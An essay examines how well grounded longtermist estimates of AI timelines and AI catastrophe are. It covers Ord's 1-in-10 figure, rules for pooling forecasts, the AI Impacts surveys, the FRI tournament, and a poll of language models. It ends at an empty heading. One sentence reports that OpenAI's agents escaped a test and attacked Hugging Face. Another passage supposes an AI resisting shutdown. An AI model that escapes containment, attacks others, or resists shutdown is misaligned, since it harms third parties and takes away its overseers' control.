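# How well grounded are estimates of AI timelines and AI catastrophe in longtermist models?

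## What longtermist models need to know, and where a probability can come from

Longtermism is the view that people today should give great weight to the interests of future people, however distant. A longtermist model compares actions by their expected effect on the whole future. Artificial intelligence (AI) has a large place in these models because it might cause a catastrophe that ends human history. Such a catastrophe would also rule out the lives of everyone who might have come afterwards, so even a small reduction in its probability could outweigh a great deal of ordinary good. The calculation is easy, but the numbers to put into it are hard to find, because nobody can measure how likely such a catastrophe is or how much a year of research reduces that likelihood.

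Suppose a young economist is choosing between a charity that hands out malaria nets and a group that tries to prevent an AI catastrophe. For the nets she can look up trials in which researchers counted deaths with nets and without. For the AI work she has to supply four inputs, or parameters:

1. The date at which AI becomes capable enough to pose the danger. Since nobody knows it, this has to be a spread of probabilities over possible dates, which forecasters call an AI timeline.
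2. The probability of catastrophe, given that such AI arrives.
3. The share of that risk that extra work removes.
4. The value of what the work would save.

The expected gain from her work is then a sum over every year t in which the AI might arrive:

P(arrival in t) × P(catastrophe, given arrival in t) × share of the risk removed by t × value saved

The date affects the third term as well as the first, because research that takes ten years to produce anything is useless if the AI arrives in five. The other inputs simply multiply. Work that removes a thousandth of a 10% risk lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points; if the true risk is 1%, the same work achieves a tenth of that. Errors multiply too, so three tenfold errors in the same direction make the answer wrong by a factor of a thousand. Dividing the cost of the work by the expected number of lives saved gives the economist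 a figure to compare with the one for nets. For that comparison she needs the actual size of the risk, whereas someone choosing between AI risk and asteroid risk might need only know which is larger.

### Which outcome the probability describes

The second and fourth inputs have to concern the same event, but "catastrophe" can refer to several kinds of event. Used alone, it means an event that kills a large share of humanity, though the threshold varies by study. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as disempowerment in which people survive but AI systems permanently control the future.

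Extinction is both a catastrophe and an existential catastrophe, but other events can be one without being the other. A disease that killed a billion people might leave the survivors able to rebuild within a few generations, which would make it a catastrophe but not an existential one. AI systems that took permanent control without killing anybody would cause an existential catastrophe even though nobody died. A consistent forecaster therefore cannot give extinction a higher probability than she gives catastrophe or existential catastrophe, but she can consider either of those two more likely than the other.

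Somebody who cares only about people now alive would consider the death of 90% of humanity nearly as bad as the death of everyone, but for a longtermist most of the loss may come from the death of the last 10%, because they could have had descendants. Multiplying a probability of mass death by the value of the entire future is therefore a serious mistake, and an easy one to make when using published estimates. In their review *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024, first published in 2020) found that some studies estimate the chance of extinction, others estimate the chance of civilisational collapse or a global catastrophe, and others don't specify a severity. In a reply to that review, *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, Baum (2020) argues that the probability depends on the severity, so analysts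 must account for severity for the number to mean much.

### Three bases for a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three ways a forecaster can try to justify a probability to a sceptic.

One source of a probability is the frequency of similar past events. To estimate the chance that a driver will crash, an insurer looks at how often similar drivers have crashed. Those drivers form the reference class, and the share of them who crashed is the base rate. The insurer has to decide which drivers count as similar, for example by city or age, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For AI, the choice can change the estimate much more, and forecasters disagree about which past events belong in the class.

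A probability can also be deduced from a theory that has passed tests. For example, anyone who knows that a die is symmetrical can state the chance of a six without throwing it.

Estimates of asteroid risk combine the two, and they show how to make a well-founded estimate of an unprecedented disaster. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. From these they work out how frequency falls as the energy of impact rises, and they extend the relationship to impacts larger than any on record. Researchers use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the skies and bring down world agriculture. The estimated frequency of such a disaster is the frequency of impacts above that threshold. The method works because the system is purely physical. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable method for AI, where the unknowns concern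 technical progress and how people will govern it.

That leaves personal judgement, in which a forecaster weighs what she knows and states how strongly she believes that the event will happen. Bayesian statisticians revise such a belief by writing the probability as odds, so that 10% becomes 1 to 9, and multiplying the odds by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the event were coming than if it were not. If two people start at 1% and 10% and both see evidence of strength 5, they end at about 5% and 36%, still far apart. Evidence of strength 1,000 would bring them to about 91% and 99%, and their starting points would hardly matter. Evidence about extinction is weak, which is why Beard and colleagues warn that starting beliefs carry disproportionate weight in this field.

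Narayanan and Kapoor deny that judgement is a separate basis for a probability. They argue that a judged probability still needs a past pattern or a theory behind it, and that calling it subjective only excuses the forecaster from saying which. This criticism seems right when the forecaster gives no reasons for the number. It is less fair when the forecaster has set out reasons so that others can challenge each one, which Beard and colleagues treat as a duty within the Bayesian approach.

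In practice most estimates mix the three. To estimate the chance that influenza experiments would start a pandemic, researchers multiplied the rate of laboratory infections by the rate of containment failures, both of which have some historical record. Beard and colleagues report that two teams applied this same simple model to the same risk and got answers that differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. The teams had to use judgement in choosing and interpreting the records. Judgement is needed even where the theory is good, because the theory may be wrong. If a calculation puts some risk at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that it contains a mistake and the risk would then be 1%, the overall risk is about one in 100,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possible mistake, and the one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake is a judgement rather than the result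 of a calculation.

The economist's parameters differ in how much they rest on each basis. Estimates of the arrival date draw on all three: measured trends in computing power and test scores, rough theories such as the assumption that a machine as able as a person needs about as much computation as a brain, and judgement about how the trends and theories bear on the AI in question. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe given arrival rest mostly on judgement, because there are no past cases and no tested theory.

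The share of risk that extra work removes is harder to ground in evidence, because it is a difference between two futures and only one will happen. A comment beneath Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a further difficulty. An analyst can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody were trying to deflect them, and then estimate what a deflection programme would change. But AI exists only because people build it, and making it controllable is part of making it sell, so it is hard to say what a world without safety work would look like. The value of what is saved depends on ethics as much as on evidence.

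### Ord's 1 in 10

The best-known estimate based on judgment comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he gave about a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI (roughly, AI whose aims conflict with human ones) would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. His estimates for nuclear war and climate change were about 1 in 1,000 each.

Ord starts from what he takes to be the overall view of experts, that there is roughly an even chance AI will outperform people at almost every task within the century. His estimate of a 1 in 10 overall risk from AI then implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives. The even chance reflects other people's judgements, while the 1 in 5 reflects Ord's own judgement of arguments he describes as "far from watertight". He asks readers to treat his figures as orders of magnitude that could easily be three times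 too high or too low, which for AI means anything from about 3% to 30%.

Ord also says that a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 in 100 doesn't disagree with him much, since it would take little evidence to move a person from one estimate to the other. The odds change from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of eleven, and one good piece of evidence could justify that. This is a fair point about belief, and he thinks either estimate would make AI a global priority. But in the economist's calculation, the same change divides the value of her work by ten.

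Ord's estimate is awkward to put into a model for two reasons. First, the 10% is the risk he thinks will remain after the efforts he expects humanity to make against the danger. A modeller who multiplied it by the share of risk that all safety work removes would count much of that work twice, so the model should include only work beyond what Ord expected. Second, the estimate's scope is unclear. His main scenario is an AI system that seizes control of the future, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into a world run by AI, without saying how much of either he includes in the 10%.

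Ord's reliance on judgement was normal for the field. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) had complained that no estimate of the risk of human extinction rested on a rigorous method suited to the task. Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources on 13 kinds of hazard and found that 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to specific models, data or analytical arguments. They sorted the methods into ten types and rated each on its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, how easily a small research group could apply it, and its usefulness for policy. No type was best overall, and each scored low on at least one of these criteria.

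The reviewers rated a single expert's opinion "Low/Medium" for rigour and "Very Low" for uncertainty. Opinion surveys scored slightly higher. Procedures in which experts see one another's reasons and then revise their answers scored higher still, and the reviewers recommended these for AI in particular. They also noted that a few hours of training can teach most people to state reliably how sure they are, but few people who had published estimates reported having had any such training. The ratings are informal. The literature they cover ends around 2019, before most of the AI estimates now in circulation, so the review is better evidence about how the field began than about its present state.

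### Combining many forecasts

Researchers who rely on judgement usually ask many people and combine the answers, and the result can depend greatly on the rule they use. If five forecasts of the same event are 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, their mean is 13.2% and their median is 5%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 3.5%. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), which are about 0.001, 0.010, 0.053, 0.111 and 1, then takes the fifth root of their product, about 0.036, and converts that back into a probability. (Averaging the logarithms of the odds is equivalent.) The rules also respond differently when one forecaster changes her estimate.

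| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Lowest falls to one in a million | 13.2% | 5% | 0.9% |
| Highest rises to 90% | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |

The mean is exactly right if one of the five has taken all the evidence into account, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which is which. Each then has a one-in-five chance of being the one to believe, so the probability of the event is the average of their probabilities. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, defends the mean on this ground. It adds that decisions depend on probabilities themselves, so a well-informed person's 50% should not be almost cancelled out because somebody else said one in a million. It also objects that the geometric rule can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen,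 and three experts each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The rule assigns 32.5% to every outcome, for a total of less than 100%. Rescaling corrects the total, but then the probability of one outcome depends on whether anybody asked about the others.

The geometric rule works best when all the forecasters are careful and well calibrated, because an extreme number then signals strong evidence. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg give the example of a coin of unknown bias. Two people start with the same beliefs, then one sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 in a different 100. Combining their beliefs about the bias geometrically gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. Someone with all the data would have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, so the rule gets the direction of the evidence right but understates its strength. The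 arithmetic mean has two humps, near 30% and 70%, and puts little weight on the 50% that the joint data favour. A reply beneath the online essay offers practical support for the geometric rule, reporting that it and the median consistently beat the mean on single yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The answers to those questions became known, so they may be a poor guide to forecasts of extinction.

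Using the median treats the forecasts at either end as likely mistakes and ignores how extreme they are. This limits the influence of a careless answer, but also that of a well-informed minority. Beard and colleagues point out a further problem for anyone who multiplies parameters. Suppose three people put the chance of arrival at 90%, 50% and 5%, and the chance of catastrophe given arrival at 2%, 40% and 20%, in the same order. Multiplying the two medians, 50% and 20%, gives an overall risk of 10%, but the three people's own overall risks are 1.8%, 20% and 1%, with a median of 1.8%.

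None of these rules fits experts who hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two experts start at 50%, and each finds independent evidence that lowers her forecast to 25%. Each piece of evidence counts 3 to 1 against the event, so together they count 9 to 1 against, and the combined probability should be 10%, lower than either forecast. If both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, it should be 50%. The economist with five forecasts therefore has to know how the forecasters reached their numbers before she can pick a rule, and her choice between the mean and the geometric rule changes the result nearly fourfold.

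None of these rules removes an error that all the forecasters share. We can treat each person's log odds as the value that the evidence supports, plus an error common to the group, plus a personal error. If the personal errors are independent, averaging across a hundred forecasters cuts their typical effect to a tenth, but it doesn't reduce the common error. If everybody's odds are five times too high, the geometric mean of the odds is also five times too high, however many forecasters there are.

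Narayanan and Kapoor think such an error is likely for AI and pushes estimates up, because people who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They concede that there are also reasons to expect underestimates, but they find those less persuasive and leave them aside because, they argue, the burden of proof lies with those who want governments to restrict AI. That argument does not establish whether the estimates are too high or too low, though it may be a sound rule for policy. Beard and colleagues note more generally that surveys often take place at conferences in close-knit fields, where people have already heard one another's views. They add that a group whose members share a bias can predict worse as it grows.

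## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers avoid relying on a single person's judgement. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts in Berkeley, has led four rounds of one such survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, among others, had polled AI experts earlier, in 2012 and 2013. Grace's series is more useful for tracking how opinion changes because she asks almost the same questions every time.

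### How AI Impacts runs the survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 survey that tried to reach everyone who had published the year before at any of six leading AI venues, five conferences and a journal. The team had working email addresses for 18,459 people, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied. The team's 2022 survey went to a random half of the authors at only two of the conferences, and 738 people (17%) replied.

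The survey invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people who worry about AI would have no special reason to accept. The team also paid respondents $50 for a survey that took most of them about 15 minutes. They first offered the money to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied much more often, so they extended the offer to everybody.

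To keep the survey short, each person gets a random selection of the questions. In 2023, 1,321 people, about half the sample, answered the most general question about human extinction. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the other half received one of two similar questions instead, and that 95% of respondents answered one of the three. The figure has been misread as meaning that half the sample skipped the question. Because the questions were assigned at random, each group should resemble the whole sample.

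### From individual answers to one date

The main question about timing is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. HLMI means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption. Half of them give the number of years until HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half give its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each respondent provides three points, such as 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50.

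The team then fits a smooth curve, from a family called gamma distributions, as closely as possible to each person's three points. The curve gives that person's probability for every future year. For each year, the team takes the mean of everybody's probabilities, and the headline date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%. In 2023, the headline date was 2047. It can be a year that no respondent named. The result would have been the same if half of the respondents had been certain that HLMI would exist by 2047 and the other half had been certain that it would not.

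Averaging the years themselves would not work, because some people answer "never", which the team records as 100 million years. In the 2023 data, among people who gave the number of years until HLMI was 90% likely, the median was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000 (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

Adamczewski also examined the other choices behind the headline date. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three of a person's points. One respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers made it 99.98% likely. Errors like this hardly change the combined result. But when Adamczewski pooled the HLMI answers with those about the automation of every occupation, for which respondents give much later dates, and took the median instead of the mean, the 50% date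 moved from 2047 to 2073. He finds the case for pooling moderately strong, but has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean.

He advises reporting at least two points on the curve, because a single year doesn't show the spread. In his version, the combined probability is 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. Individuals differ far more than those figures suggest. A quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. The economist from the previous section needs the whole curve anyway. Even in Grace's 2023 version, which has its midpoint in 2047, HLMI has a 10% chance by 2027, which is too soon for slow research to help.

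### How the dates have moved

Grace and her colleagues carried out the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu, they wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people they had invited by mistake.

| Round | Replies | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | Median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment |
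|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

The forecast date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, according to Grace and colleagues (Portfolio.hu gives 2059 for 2022). It then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year. The wider range of venues in 2023 does not seem to explain this shift, because respondents from the two original conferences held much the same views as the full sample.

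The 2023 round came after the launch of ChatGPT and a year of rapid progress, so a large revision may have been reasonable. But anyone who used the 2022 date in a model would have had to move it 18 years earlier within two and a half years. Either those years brought a great deal of new evidence or the researchers had little confidence in their earlier dates. The survey results fit both explanations, and under either one the economist should expect the date to change again in the next round.

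### The probability of catastrophe

In the general risk question, respondents estimate the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to existential catastrophe as defined earlier. A second version covers only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI, and a third sets a limit of 100 years. In 2023 the medians were 5%, 10% and 5%. The second version had the highest median even though it describes a narrower event, a first sign of how much wording affects the answers.

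For the general question, the 2023 mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of these answers ran from 0% to 70%. High answers can raise the mean well above the median, because an answer can be far above 5% but at most five points below it. For example, if ten people answered 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.3%, and the last two answers would account for nearly three quarters of the total.

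The choice between mean and median therefore changes the value of the economist's work by a factor of three. Using the geometric mean of odds doesn't solve this problem, because at least one respondent in twenty answered 0%, and a single 0% makes the combined result 0%. An analyst could replace the zeros with a small number, but the result would then depend heavily on the number chosen.

In the latest round, Portfolio.hu reports, the median for the general question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The doubling of the median exaggerates the change. In 2023, about 47% of respondents already gave at least 10%, when the three versions are combined and weighted by number of respondents. People tend to answer in round numbers, and few choose anything between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once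 more than half of respondents give at least 10%. The mean rose by only about two points.

The economist's second parameter is the probability of catastrophe given that the AI arrives. Neither average quite measures this, because the general question doesn't assume arrival. Multiplying its answers by the probability of HLMI would count the doubt about arrival twice. Another question in the survey fits better. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the last outcome got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%.

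That mean had been 14% in 2022. Over the same period, researchers came to expect HLMI much sooner but became slightly less worried about how it would turn out. A modeller who shortens the timeline therefore can't assume that the experts would also raise the risk.

The answers also leave unclear which disasters respondents had in mind. AI Impacts concedes that they don't separate the probability of literal extinction from that of disempowerment or other terrible outcomes, and that some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments. Journalists who report a "risk of extinction" of 5% or 10% are claiming more than the question supports.

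### Whether those who replied are typical

The response rate was 15% in an earlier round and 10% in the latest, so the views of most of the researchers invited are unknown. Those who were worried about AI may well have been more likely to take part.

Grace replies that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction. She adds that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%. She also compared respondents by how much thought they had given to the social effects of machines smarter than people. Only 10.3% said "a great deal", a group that should include most professional safety researchers. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave the same median as everybody else, 5%, so removing the enthusiasts doesn't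 change the main result.

These are good answers to the charge that safety activists swamped the survey, but they are weaker evidence about people who refused to take part. Completion rates cover only people who had already started, and in 2022 only 73% of them finished, so that defence is weaker for the earlier round. In 2023, a further 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, though extinction came up only on the third page they could see. Dropping the most interested respondents also doesn't correct for the absence of researchers who discarded the invitation because they think the subject is a distraction.

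AI Impacts has tried to find out how many researchers decline its surveys because of their opinions. In 2024 it gave non-respondents a link through which they could explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve out of tens of thousands did so, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Grace mentions 10% of non-respondents as a rough figure, but doubts that it is so high. If it were, and all of them would have given very low probabilities, the share of researchers in the latest round who give at least 10% would fall from 51% to about 46%, and the median would drop back below 10%. The same correction would leave the 2023 median at 5%.

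A more general difference in willingness to respond would bias the results more. In 2023, 58% of respondents put at least a 5% chance on extremely bad outcomes. A population split evenly on that view would have produced the same figure if about 17% of the researchers who hold it had replied and about 13% of those who don't. The vague invitation and $50 payment can't rule out a four-point gap in response rates. If researchers who hold the view had been twice as likely to reply, their true share would be 41%. So even quite strong response bias would leave a large minority of AI researchers who see a serious risk, though it would make the exact median unreliable.

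Some evidence suggests that the median is fragile. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the two conferences Grace used in 2016 and 2022, offering the same range of outcomes for HLMI as Grace's surveys. Of the 2,652 people they contacted, 524 (about 20%) replied. Grace and colleagues report that the median for "extremely bad" was 2%, compared with 5% in all of AI Impacts' rounds from 2016 to 2023. The gap is small in absolute terms, but using 2% instead of 5% would cut the value of the economist's work by more than half.

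Some biases may instead make the results less alarming. For the 2023 survey, Grace's team looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers who work in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. People in Asia were also less likely to reply, and respondents who had studied there as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest and gave higher risks. AI Impacts concludes that correcting for this would make the results more alarming.

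### Whom the survey leaves out

Even if everyone invited had responded, the survey would cover only people who publish at the six venues. Frontier companies, which build the most capable systems, now publish less there, and according to Portfolio.hu, the survey team thinks these companies' researchers are probably under-represented. Those researchers see new systems first, so having too few of them matters most for the timeline estimates.

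Nobody has surveyed them in a way that would fill the gap. In 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. But Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and those with something to say were the most likely to agree. It acknowledges that the group is not representative and includes too many members of safety teams. The interviews show that some insiders are very worried, but not how common such worry is.

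Surveys of other groups show that results depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is put. Michael and colleagues (2022) polled researchers in computational linguistics, and 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Portfolio.hu cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. This doesn't contradict AI Impacts' findings, because a researcher can believe that extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about fake videos, which 83% of respondents in AI Impacts' latest round considered a substantial or extreme concern.

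The newest polls cover policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier systems. This may be a poll that the news outlet Cybernews ran online from 1 to 9 October. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, that poll surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, and nearly 40% of them wanted slower development. The two figures are compatible if enough others wanted to stop it altogether.

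Even if Cybernews had chosen its 103 respondents at random, chance could have moved a result near 40% by nine or ten points in either direction. The respondents also disagreed about whether artificial general intelligence, defined as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, already exists. About 22% said it does, while 52% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

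AI Impacts' larger sample was more evenly split in December 2024. Respondents were asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Opinion may have shifted since then, particularly after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked the company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. But the surveys' questions and samples differ too much to measure any shift.

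### The same question put to language models

In November 2026, Kauk put AI Impacts' general risk question to 241 large language models from 33 developers. He asked each model five times at each reasoning level it offered and averaged the five answers. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human answers from 2023 varied five times as much.

The models' close agreement is less impressive than it would be among 241 people who had worked separately because, Kauk argues, the models' answers are probably not independent judgements. Developers train the models on much of the same text, which may include the survey question and published answers to it, and then adjust how they respond. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk thinks they plausibly repeat an average of what people have written. If so, their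 answers contain the errors of human opinion but little of the disagreement.

Two of his findings are harder to explain as models simply repeating published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher risks: about 7% for a typical model at the cheapest end and 13% at the most expensive end. Models that reasoned for longer gave roughly the same estimate but a higher upper limit. Kauk considers whether capable systems might be starting to draw on knowledge of their own abilities, and says his data are consistent with this but don't show it. One test would be to withhold published estimates from a model's training and see whether it still arrived at 10%. Until someone does that, the economist should give the models' answers almost no weight beyond that of the human sources they probably come from.

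### From what researchers believe to what is likely

Human respondents aren't fully independent either, but the larger problem is that they may lack forecasting skill. *Thousands of AI Authors* warns that its respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting. They disagree so widely that most of them must be far from the truth, whatever it is. Grace and colleagues note that the average of many poor guesses can still be quite accurate, though not if the guessers share an error. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, which would make the estimated dates too early.

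Grace defends the surveys on more modest grounds. People had often said that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously, and a government that believed this could reasonably have ignored the danger. The surveys show that the claim is false. They can show this even if the respondents' forecasts are inaccurate, as long as a good many respondents answered sincerely.

To use the respondents' probabilities as her own, the economist has to assume that AI researchers' beliefs are accurate on these questions. That assumption is easier to defend for dates than for catastrophe. Researchers watch progress every day, and Grace's team checked their forecasts against that experience by asking how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they entered it. Extending those rates forward gave a median of 19 more years, not far from the 24 that the 2023 respondents gave for HLMI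 directly. Because the same people supplied both numbers, the agreement shows that their views are consistent, not that they are right, but it does tie the dates to something they have seen. Researchers get no similar feedback from their work on whether governments would restrain a dangerous system, or whether people could regain control after losing it.

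## Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and Delphi studies

AI Impacts' respondents answered alone, in about 15 minutes, and their payment didn't depend on their answers. Other researchers have tried to get better judgements by changing those conditions. In a forecasting tournament, participants spend weeks or months on the questions, write down their reasons, argue with people who disagree, and can win money for good forecasts or persuasive arguments. A standing panel answers at regular intervals, so researchers can see whether its members have changed their minds. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Beard and colleagues recommended Delphi-style procedures for AI.

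This effort helps the economist only if it makes the forecasts more accurate, and in the largest tournament on existential risk it hardly changed them.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, ran this 59-question tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, whose track records came mostly from questions about politics and economics that resolved within two years, and 89 experts on AI, other particular hazards or existential risk in general.

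*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and participants debated and forecast again. In the last stage, they could revise their forecasts once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

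The main AI questions covered catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, which included any event that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Neither question covered permanent disempowerment, so the results aren't directly comparable with Ord's estimate of 1 in 10.

### Paying people to predict one another

Tournament organisers usually reward accuracy through a scoring rule, a formula based on the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A simple rule charges her the square of the distance between her stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is q but states p, she expects to lose

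q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This expected penalty is smallest when p equals q, so a forecaster minimizes it by reporting her true belief. If humanity went extinct, though, nobody would be left to collect the first part of the penalty. The second part, (1 − q)p², is smallest when p is zero, so a forecaster who cared only about money would always report a zero probability of extinction. Even without that problem, she would have to wait until 2100 to be paid. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good near-term proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find.

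FRI's answer was reciprocal scoring. For questions about events after 2030, each participant gave her own probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Her score rose the closer these predictions came to their actual forecasts, so the organisers could calculate it as soon as the tournament ended. FRI also paid for persuasive arguments and for correct forecasts of nearer events, such as a small pandemic. Scott Alexander, in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), notes that most of the payments rewarded things other than predicting extinction, which reduces the incentive to give it a probability of zero.

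A high reciprocal score is evidence of a forecaster's good judgement about the future only if the people whose answers she predicts are themselves trying to work out the truth, and their answers follow the evidence. In that case, the best way to predict their answers is to study the evidence carefully. She must also not know anything important that they don't. An engineer who had seen an alarming unreleased system might believe the risk was 20%, but if everyone else would say 3%, she would score best by predicting 3%.

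Finally, participants must not all rely on the same published number, since they could then predict one another perfectly and still be wrong. This was a real danger in the tournament, because the background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, and four of them were 5%.

Forecasters with high reciprocal scores tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this extends to forecasts about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has begun scoring the tournament's short-run questions. As the questions about 2030 resolve, FRI plans to examine whether the best forecasters hold systematically different views on long-term risk, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

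### What the two groups predicted

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, superforecasters gave 2.13% and AI experts around four times that.

The two groups also disagreed about other dangers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median expert put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This suggests that a forecaster's AI estimate partly reflects how fragile she thinks the world is in general, as well as what she knows about AI.

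The medians don't show how widely individual estimates varied. Among all participants who gave AI extinction a probability above zero, one in twenty put it at about one in a million or less, while at least one put it at 22%.

After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and just over 20 AI experts answered a survey about what would happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070, a question closer to the economist's second parameter.

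| Probability that AI causes extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, all tournament forecasts | 0.38% | 3% |
| By 2100, only people who answered the later survey | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Among people who answered the later survey, the experts' median was nine times the superforecasters'. The ratio fell to six when the question assumed AGI by 2070, and to little more than two when the period was extended to 2200. So part of the disagreement about this century is about how soon things will happen. Like the answers to AI Impacts' general risk question, the 0.38% already includes doubts about AGI's arrival.

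Superforecasters mostly defended their low estimates by arguing that it would be hard to kill everyone. Millions of people live in deserts, on small islands or in remote forests, and they thought an AI system that wanted resources or wanted to avoid being switched off would have little reason to hunt them all down. They added that governments would fight back and that AI had disappointed people before. Participants who gave higher estimates cited fast progress in AI, engineered diseases as a possible means, and the commercial pressure to put AI in charge of important systems. The argument about remote survivors is a good reason to think extinction less likely than catastrophe, but it is little evidence about whether the survivors would control their own future.

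Although the superforecasters gave lower probabilities, both groups gave AI the largest share when FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks.

### How much weight the gap deserves

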